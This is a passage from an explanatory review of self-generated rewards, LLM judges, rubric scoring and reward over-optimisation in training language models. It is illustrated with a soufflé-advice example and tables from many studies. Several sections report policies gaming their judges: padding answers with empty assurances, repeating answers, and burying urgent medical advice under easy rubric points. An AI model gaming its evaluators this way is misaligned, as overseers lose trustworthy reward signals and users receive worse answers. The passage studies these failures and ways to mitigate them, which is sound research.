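2. A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the majority answer, so a sudden change in the policy doesn't immediately change the labels.
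3. The slow copy labels each question by its majority answer to the rephrased version.

The slow copy, called the teacher, is an average of earlier versions of the same model, so the feedback is still self-generated. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on competition problems from the MATH dataset. MATH500 contains similar problems, GSM8K contains easier grade-school ones, and AIME 2024 is the hardest of the three tests.

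| Reward | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 17.2 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 15.7 |
| Token-level entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 | 15.6 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 15.1 |
| Slow copy | 80.8 | 92.4 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 13.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report that training no longer collapsed, which is the method's main benefit. Accuracy gains over simpler self-generated rewards are modest on MATH500 and larger on GSM8K, while on AIME all three versions did slightly worse. Reasoning probably improved less than the GSM8K scores suggest. A model that solves 72% of competition problems should solve more than 28% of grade-school ones, so before training it may often have given its answers in the wrong format.

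Rephrasing a question can expose errors that depend on its wording, but it is less useful against errors that persist across wordings. A model that wrongly recommends opening the oven early will probably do so whether the user asks about "checking on" or "looking at" the soufflé, and the agreement between the two majority answers is then taken as confirmation. A slowly updated copy of the model has the same weakness because it starts with the same error.

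### Keeping the less popular answers

When the majority is wrong, training can remove the right answer from the model's samples altogether. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this danger. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied how much exploration is needed to prevent it. They use "exploration" to mean any addition to the reward or loss that keeps the model's probability spread over many answers.

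One form of exploration pulls all the answers towards equal probability. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a question with ten possible answers and a reward for agreement, the model settles on one answer if the strength of this pull is below 0.1. Above 0.278, the model gives all ten the same probability, which is useless. In between, the outcome depends on how strongly the model favoured one answer at the start.

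They also tested a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient c times −log(share of samples with that answer). If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven receives 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of 0.13c, while the eighth receives only its bonus of 2.08c. The rare answer therefore receives the higher reward when c is above 0.514.

Hwang and Hwang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. With ordinary majority-vote training, 66–79% of the problems that the model hadn't already settled collapsed onto one answer. With the bonus at 0.6, at most 2% did. They added this bonus before GRPO, the training algorithm, divided the rewards in each group by their spread. When they added the same bonus after this division instead, 62–77% of the problems collapsed.

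The accuracy figures closely match the sharpening account. Before training, a single sampled answer was right 35.4% of the time. Majority-vote training raised this to 48.1%, just below the 50% that the model would reach by always giving the answer it originally gave most often. With the bonus, accuracy was only 36.5%. But the bonus kept more right answers available. At least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it.

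Those extra right answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate reward model chose one of the 32 samples, it chose a right answer on 56.9% of problems for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. So neither kind of self-training helped on these problems for a developer with a good selector.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that when exploration treats all answers alike, it never changes their order. It could hold the soufflé answers at 0.6 and 0.4 or pull both towards 0.5, but it couldn't put "no" ahead. The proof applies to each question in isolation. In a real network, training on one question can change the answer to another, and the top answer to some questions did change in their experiments, but nothing in the reward steers such changes towards the right answer. To correct a wrong majority reliably,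 the reward has to treat right and wrong answers differently.

### When the model can check its answer

He and colleagues found such a reward in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 25 + 3 × 7. Finding the expression may take many attempts, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic. They had a model propose solutions, prompted the same model to judge whether each one was correct, and used its judgment as the reward.

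Using the model's own verdicts on arithmetic puzzles as the reward worked much better than rewarding average log-probability, for base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the checker's mistakes, but they then recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. The model itself applied the rules of arithmetic, so the feedback was self-generated, although He et al. class it as an external reward because those rules don't change with the model. In this case, the feedback did correct the model's own errors.

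The method still depended on the starting model. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from over 60% to over 80%. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case because simple arithmetic can show whether an answer is right, which isn't possible for cooking advice.

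## What happens when a model is trained hard against a flawed judge?

The model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, so its reward keeps rising while its answers stop improving and often get worse. A stronger judge reduces the problem, and showing the judge a few correct answers largely prevented it in one experiment on school maths. But some of a judge's errors are harmless and a few help training, so a judge's accuracy on a test set poorly predicts how well it will train a model.

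### How rare errors become common

Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's answers about soufflés ends with "Professional bakers confirm this", and that the judge wrongly gives those answers an extra point. A test on a few hundred answers could easily miss the flaw. But if the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, fully optimising the penalised reward multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the share with the phrase rises from 0.1% to 96%. Training past the point where a higher reward still means better responses is called reward over-optimisation.

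A judge that overrates every answer equally does no such damage, because training compares answers with one another. For the same reason, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for over-optimisation in diverging curves, where the training judge's scores rise while a better judge's scores for the same answers fall. A fixed bias can't cause this divergence because it shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount.

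Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's errors grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric and three stronger models rechecking its verdicts. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 10% of all criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged to be newly met, all three stronger models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

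### The 2022 scaling law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement of this effect. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

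gold score = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The score is zero for the starting policy, and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| KL divergence from the start | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
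| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.07 |

The score peaks at 1.79, when the KL divergence is about 20, and further training undoes nearly all of the gain. Meanwhile, the smaller reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

The falling gold score implies that the judge has errors other than random noise, such as biases that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues show that if the judge's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. If the noise varied as much as quality itself, true quality would rise by half a point for each point gained in the score.

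Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same law describes overoptimization in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of gold scores. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, and correcting for length didn't prevent it either.

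The original law left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement over the starting policy. Leaving out constants, it is

largest gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit by only 41%, and only if K is large enough to use the extra data. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy, so the formula still needs testing under reinforcement learning.

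### Rewarding a model for its own "Yes"

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, let the model in training judge its own answers. Qwen3-4B-Base attempted grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, then received each problem with its own solution and final answer, and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes", so a probability of 0.9 earned −0.11 and 0.5 earned −0.69. Training used a variant of GRPO, with six solutions to each problem.

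Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the correct answers. As in the earlier maths experiments, some of this gain may come from the model learning to box its answers, since a program counted only boxed ones. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well as using the model as it changed during training.

When the researchers continued training far beyond this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problem. They repeated the final answer many times or included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to say yes.

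Adding more judges didn't prevent the collapse. In one run, the reward was the average score from four judges: the model itself and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but the policy learned to produce empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, likewise found that averaging several judges' rubric scores did no better than using the best individual judge. Their ensemble beat every individual judge when they gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. However, leaving out those answers can't catch phrases that fool every judge.

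A small set of anchor labels (trusted labels that keep self-generated feedback correct) did prevent the collapse. For 10% of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training. With true answers on only 1% of prompts, accuracy declined slightly.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose the judge gives a "Yes" probability of 0.99 to a wrong solution full of assurances and 0.95 to a correct one without them. On an ordinary prompt, the wrong solution's reward is 0.04 higher. If the judge has the true answer, its "Yes" probability for the wrong solution might drop to 0.001, for a reward of −6.9. If this happens on 1% of prompts, it lowers the average reward by about 0.07, which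 is more than the assurances add. The policy has no information about which prompts have known answers, so it gets the highest reward by solving them all.

These results come from one small model on problems with a single correct number as the answer. Soufflé advice has no such answer, so an anchor there would have to be a judgement trusted by cooks. Stopping early also avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires correct answers too.

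Changing the question gave Rentschler and Roberts some control over what the model learned. In one experiment, they included the true answer in each training prompt, then tested the models with a random answer in its place. Models rewarded for correct answers mostly learned to justify whatever answer they received. A model rewarded for solutions that follow logically from the problem solved more than 80% of the problems despite the misleading answers.

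In another experiment, the model answered questions about a passage and earned one reward for matching the known answer and a second if the reply to "Does the passage support this answer?" was "Yes". On a separate test in which passages contradict common knowledge, it scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% without the second reward and 28.2% before training. This suggests that a well-chosen question can teach a habit that carries over to new data. But on DROP, one of the eight training datasets, adding the second reward lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the 33.3% the model scored before training.

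### Which errors will training find?

A judge in a new domain must not systematically prefer features that the policy can easily produce. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard leaderboard, for such preferences.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Rewrite a correct solution from about 170 words to 480 | The oldest model favoured long solutions, while several newer ones penalised them |
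| Overconfidence | Put "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Agreement with the user | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | The models preferred the wrong answer 24–63% of the time |
| Position | Move the correct option in a list | Results varied by 2–28% |
| Model-specific style | Compare rewards with how typical the text is of a particular language model | Weak correlations, about 0.1 on average but 0.2–0.4 for some language models |

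The length results show that a correction can go too far. The newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. For the cooking assistant, the most troublesome bias may be agreement with the user, because people often suggest an explanation when they ask for help. If a cook writes "I think I over-whisked the egg whites", a judge with this bias rewards agreement whether or not over-whisking was the problem.

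Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from the reward models. To remove the length bias, for example, they averaged the hidden states for long answers and for short ones, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from each new hidden state before scoring. This reduced the biases for length, position and confidence without much loss of accuracy. It didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with users, because the models then also favored agreement less when the user was right. The method needs paired examples of each bias, so a developer must already know which biases to look for.

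Judges also differ in how much they favour their own text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". For answers that failed a criterion, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On instruction following, the ratio was above 1 for all but one of twelve judges, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On code, it was 20 for GPT-5, which made few errors, and close to 1 for several others. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points, although some judges were harsher on their own answers.

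A model that gives its own answer a high score isn't necessarily biased, since the answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted judgement of the same answer from the model's own score. Studies that allow for quality still find mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own model families by 3.80% and 2.63%, while the Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.78%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and neither removing the rubric nor hiding which model wrote the answer made much difference.

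All these studies measured self-preference in evaluation, so its effect during training is less certain. If a model grades only its own answers, an equal bonus for all of them cancels out, so self-preference would matter only if the model favoured its most typical answers. That would have much the same effect as sharpening. Self-preference is a more obvious danger when the model's answers are compared with a person's, for example in a cooking benchmark with human-written references.

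### A judge without the context

An accurate judge can still do harm if it lacks the information needed to judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that its sources didn't say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When the same judge was also shown the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100–300 per square foot.

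The researchers then had a model revise its answers using a judge's comments. A program checked whether the answers met requirements such as a word limit.

| Feedback for the revision | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 |
| Comments from a judge that saw only the answer | 70 |
| Comments from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88 |
| No comments, only a prompt to revise | 87 |
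| A correct list of the failed requirements | 90 |

Using the judge without the instructions gave worse results than using no judge. After its comments, the model met 90 requirements it had previously failed but failed 331 it had previously met. On a smaller set of answers, the score fell with each round, from 85.1% to 73.1%, 70.6% and then 68.3%.

A more realistic version of the experiment let the judge see the user's request but not the extra requirements, as if the developer had put them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by eight percentage points. A cooking forum's unwritten preferences would be hidden from a judge in a similar way. The experiment revised answers without changing the model's weights, so it shows how misleading the judge's comments can be but not how much damage they would do in training.

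### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

A rubric can supply some of the missing context, but a model can learn to exploit a rubric too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a clear example. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a reward that added up the rubric criteria each answer met. It then scored the model's answers to test questions both on detailed criteria like those used in training and on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer made the right decision for that user.

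| Model | Detailed criteria | Physicians' separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Physicians wrote the second set of criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets, so the result only approximates a comparison with expert ratings. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they also preferred the untrained model, one judge 66% of the time and another 94%.

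The trained model wrote answers four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore the score, so length alone hadn't caused the drop.

The researchers traced the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets a model offset a missing decision with easy additions. They edited the untrained model's answers to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

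Their remedy groups related criteria. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This recovered some of the loss, though the score stayed well below the untrained model's. The choice of groups also matters. If the formula, the dose and the explanation formed one group in the earlier bicarbonate example, neither response would earn credit for that group. The dangerous response would then score higher than the safer one, because it would still earn 0.10 for noting the severity.

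Mahmoud and colleagues separate errors in checking a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. The checking errors fell into three similarly common types: passing a criterion when the answer met only part of it, assuming content that the answer didn't state, and accepting a statement that was on the right topic but made a different point. If a criterion asks for both the cause of a collapsed soufflé and a way to prevent it, a weak judge may pass an answer that gives only the cause. The better judge made far fewer of these errors. Even after training with that judge, strong models ranked the trained policy above the untrained one when they used the rubric, but below it when they didn't. The trained policy's answers covered more but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

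*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers could also get high rubric scores by asserting their own correctness, as they did with Rentschler and Roberts's judges. The paper countered this by having the judge quote supporting text for each criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a better judge. They give the policy the rubric, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. When it stopped shrinking, the stronger judges' scores had usually stopped rising too. In every run, the gap reached its low point within 100 training steps of the scores' peak. The measure can detect stalled learning but not omissions in the rubric.

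Comparisons with experts so far mostly concern individual verdicts. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), the eight-billion-parameter judge used in training matched doctors' labels with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.85 for GPT-4.1. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts judged that 13–15% of the criteria shouldn't count for the response being graded, although an ordinary rubric requires a pass or fail on every criterion.

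Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing to the untrained model's. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers 1% of the time and the other preferred them 90% of the time.

### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong scores have no effect on training, and some speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why with a simple model of reinforcement learning. In it, the push on each answer is

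push = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose that the best explanation of a collapsed soufflé deserves a reward of 1, a vague but correct one deserves 0.8, and every other answer deserves −1. If the model produces these with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%, the average reward is −0.62. Training pushes the model toward an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This push is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the vague one, so the vague answer becomes dominant first. By then, the best answer is so rare, and its advantage over the average so small, that progress toward it almost stops.

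Now suppose the judge wrongly gives the vague answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best answer gets a positive push, of 0.020. This less accurate judge trains the model faster. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

| Error in the score | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the model learns the bad answer |
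| A bad answer that the model often gives gets a middling score | Harmful: the model can get stuck on it |
| A poor answer gets the wrong score, but one still below average | Harmless |
| An answer that the model almost never gives gets the wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer that the model often gives gets a low score | Can help: the model moves on to better answers |

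The fourth row is compatible with the example of the bakers' assurance, which started in one answer in a thousand and took over, because the proof covers only a fixed amount of training. For the proof to hold over longer training, the wrongly scored answer must be exponentially rarer at the start. Errors that are harmless in a short run can therefore cause over-optimisation in a long one.

The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two requirements. When one was much easier than the other, rewarding the model 0.5 for each sometimes taught it only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it met both taught it both. In other cases, only partial credit worked, because the model met both requirements too rarely to learn from an all-or-nothing reward.

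If errors differ this much in their effects, counting a reward model's errors should predict training results poorly. To test this, Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually made accuracy a better predictor, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The researchers measured improvement with another reward model, whose biases may have affected these figures.

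*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar mismatch in creative writing. It compared judges that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge trained on Reddit votes, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the reference judge in seven of eight comparisons.

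When the judges and policies had four billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 points on a chess-style rating scale and then fell to 501. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. A follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive.

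## How much human preference data is still needed, and for what?

A few thousand human labels from the target domain can train a fairly accurate reward model, and a few hundred can measure and correct a judge's average bias. Nearly all of these experiments used labels from the same kind of data they tested on, so they show how to use fewer labels within a domain but not how to do without them in a new one. A model can replace human labelers fairly well when the labels apply the developer's own judgement to more cases, less well when they report what a community prefers, and not at all when the decision belongs to the people affected.

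### Stretching a small set of labels

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset's labels and then had it label the rest. Most of the method consists of deciding which of its labels to keep:

1. The reward model gives each of the two answers to a question a probability of being good.
2. If enough pairs have one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, the researchers keep those pairs.
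3. If not, they keep pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3, which can include two good answers of which one is better.
4. If too few pairs pass either test, training stops.
5. Otherwise, the reward model trains on the pairs kept so far and labels the data again.

If the model gives two soufflé answers probabilities of 0.62 and 0.41, the pair passes the test in step 2. A pair at 0.95 and 0.60 passes only the test in step 3, and a pair at 0.58 and 0.52 passes neither. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3 8B.

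| Dataset | 15% of the labels (%) | After self-training (%) | All the labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless chats | 56.90 | 68.56 | 70.45 |
| Summaries | 58.01 | 68.42 | 68.61 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.54 | 74.46 | 73.92 |
| Stack Overflow | 69.00 | 70.80 | 69.00 |

Across three models and these four datasets, self-training raised accuracy by an average of 7.88 points, to 0.3 points below the accuracy from training on all the labels. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so its row isn't evidence about human data. On Stack Overflow, adding the other 85% of the labels didn't raise accuracy, even without self-training.

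Correct labels on easy pairs can fix a reward model's mistakes on harder ones, because the model applies what it learns from one pair to others. These gains are therefore compatible with the finding that training on a model's confidence mostly entrenches its errors. The effect fades quickly. A second round of easy pairs helped least and lowered accuracy in one case, so the researchers switched to closer comparisons.

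The seed labels came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the experiment did not test a new domain. The supporting proof also assumes that the starting model is right more than half the time. That assumption can fail in a new domain, as it nearly did for the reward models trained on mathematics preferences, which were right about 50% of the time on chat. Checking the assumption also takes labels. Distinguishing a model from one that guesses takes about 200 labels if the model is right 57% of the time, and about 1,100 if it is right 53% of the time.

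He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler filter in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. Their model compares two responses directly, and they kept only labels it gave a probability of at least 0.8. They note that keeping every label would not have improved the model.

One study combined eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs and gave Llama 3 8B the labels for one-sixteenth of them, or 43,750 pairs. The model's score on RewardBench rose from 68.83% to 84.19% over three rounds, close to the 86.21% it reached when trained on all the labels. But 43,750 labels is still a lot, and would cost about $57,000 at the $1.30 per human pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. The labelled pairs also came from the same eight datasets as the unlabelled ones.

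A smaller model, Gemma 2B, gained less. Starting with a quarter of the labels, it rose from 52.44% to 62.54%. It reached 65.76% with all the labels. On the hard chat questions it stayed at about 36%, well below chance.

One of their tests came closer to a change of domain. PairRM, a small reward model that other researchers had already trained, labelled a large new dataset without seeing any of the dataset's own labels. Its average score rose from 58.03% to 70.12%. Nearly all of this gain came from safety questions, where its score rose from 39.80% to 88.91%, while its score on hard chat questions fell from 53.29% to 42.98%. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that loss, and would need labels for each kind of question to find it.

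### A few thousand labels from the target domain

Unlabelled responses are much easier to collect than preferences. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses them in the first of two stages of training a reward model. In this stage, a language model learns to write two responses to a prompt, one after the other, without a label for which is better. In the second stage, it learns from labelled pairs to predict which response is preferred, given the prompt and both responses.

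The second stage also softens the labels, so that the model aims to give the preferred response a probability of 0.9, not 1.

For summarisation, the researchers gave each version of the model the same 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries and varied the first stage.

| First stage | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general pairs, including some summaries | 71.6 |
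| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

Unlabelled data raised accuracy by 18.2 points. Training on data without summaries accounted for 10.9 of those points, and switching to data with summaries added the other 7.3. Learning how responses relate to prompts apparently matters at least as much as seeing the new domain.

All 5,000 labels came from the target domain, so the result shows that unlabelled data makes such labels more effective. In a related test, a model trained on 3,000 summarisation labels reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. The first model used 97% fewer summarisation labels, but it had already learned from about 400,000 general preference pairs, so labels from other domains contributed to its accuracy.

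Specialist fields are where labels are hardest to get. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 medical preference pairs. The model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. It then wrote up to five step-by-step answers to each question and scored them by its own uncertainty:

score = −(uncertainty about the final answer) + λ × (average uncertainty at the most uncertain steps)

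Uncertainty here means entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. The idea is that good reasoning involves considering alternatives before reaching a firm conclusion. In an invented example with λ = 0.5, an answer that is uncertain along the way (1.6) and confident at the end (0.2) scores 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.6. A second answer, confident throughout (0.4 and 0.2), scores 0. A third, uncertain throughout (1.6 and 1.2), scores −0.4. Training compares each score with the group's average, so it makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely, and hardly changes the second.

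The trained model agreed with the medical preferences 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a separate reward model with PPO and 70.1% for DPO, all using the same 3,000 pairs. These labels also came from the target domain. It is unclear how closely they reflect doctors' views, because Zhao and colleagues say annotation came from "experts or heuristic signals". They also used the 500 test pairs to choose how long to train, which probably inflated the result slightly.

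The score contains no medical knowledge, so an answer that weighs several diagnoses and then confidently picks the wrong one scores well. Accuracy on general preferences also kept rising with more labels, from 63.0% with 500 pairs to 75.7% with 3,000.

### Auditing a judge

Developers can also use human labels to check a judge instead of to train a reward model. Suppose the developer of the cooking assistant wants to know how often cooks prefer the new version's answers to the old version's. A judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and picks the new version's in 70% of them. The developer then chooses another 500 pairs at random and has both the judge and cooks label them. The judge picks the new version's answer in 71% of these pairs and the cooks in 62%, and they disagree on 20% of them.

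Pooling all the labels would barely help. The 500 human labels would pull the 10,000 machine labels down from 70% to only 69.6%. It works better to use the audit to measure the judge's bias, and then subtract it:

corrected estimate = 70% − (71% − 62%) = 61%

To find the margin of error, count a preference for A as 1 and for B as 0. The difference between judge and cook is then 1 or −1 on 20% of pairs and 0 on the rest, with an average of 0.09. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.09² = 0.192, and the variance of the judge's own labels is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The standard error is

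√(0.192/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 62%, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/500), or 2.2 points. The audit removed the judge's bias, but the 10,000 machine labels hardly improved the precision. About 580 human labels alone would have been as precise, so the judge saved the developer from collecting about 80 more.

How much human preference data a judge saves depends on how often it disagrees with people. In the next table, the bias stays at nine points and only the rate of disagreement changes.

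| Judge and cooks disagree on | Standard error of the corrected estimate (points) | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 1.4 | about 1,150 |
| 20% of pairs | 2.0 | about 580 |
| 35% of pairs | 2.7 | about 330 |

When the judge and humans disagree 10% of the time, nearly all the disagreements go the same way and the error is easy to subtract, but at 35% most of them cancel out, and the correction makes the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. Giving the judge less weight avoids this. In the original example, multiplying both of the judge's percentages by 0.58 gives an estimate of 61.4% with a standard error of 1.8 points, a gain equivalent to adding about 220 human labels.

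### Training on corrected labels

The same subtraction works inside a training objective. Liu and colleagues describe a machine label as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer a response. For guarantees on recovering human preferences from such labels, they point to Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. That paper traces the idea to survey statistics from the 1970s and to a recent method called prediction-powered inference. Its version of DPO minimises

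loss(machine-labelled pairs) − [loss(audited pairs, judge's labels) − loss(audited pairs, people's labels)]

Each loss is an average DPO loss, so the formula has the same form as 70 − (71 − 62). Where the judge and the person agree, the two terms in the bracket cancel. Suppose they disagree on a pair, and the policy implies a 69% chance that the judge's choice is better. The loss is 0.37 with the judge's label and 1.17 with the person's, so the correction adds 0.80. Training can reduce this added loss by moving the policy towards the person's choice. With 500 audited pairs and 10,000 others, each audited pair counts twenty times as much as each of the others.

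The audited answers may come from a different model than the machine-labelled ones. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each audited pair by how much more likely the model that wrote the machine-labelled answers was to produce it than the model that wrote the audited ones. Weighting doesn't help if the audited set lacks a kind of answer altogether.

Their theorem limits how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants, the limit under the stronger of two sets of conditions is

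√(v/N) + √(v × ν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

Here N is the number of machine labels, n is the number of human labels, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and v is the complexity of the models that training can choose among. Adding machine labels shrinks only the first term, so human labels are still needed even if machine labels are unlimited. Halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep the second term the same. Under the weaker conditions, the first two square roots become fourth roots, so halving either term takes sixteen times as many labels instead of four.

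For a new domain, the most important assumption is that human and machine labels cover the same distribution of prompts. The guarantee doesn't hold if human labels on engineering questions are used to correct a judge's errors about cooking, so the audit has to use human labels from the target domain.

The experiments covered film reviews, summaries and chat. Xia and colleagues gave their judges known biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, and the judges then agreed with the trusted labels only 63–67% of the time. The corrected methods did better than simply mixing the two kinds of labels, and almost as well as training with trusted labels for every example. But the trusted labels also came from models (a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Claude Haiku for the rest). The experiments are therefore a fair test of the statistics, but they don't show whether the method recovers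 what people want.

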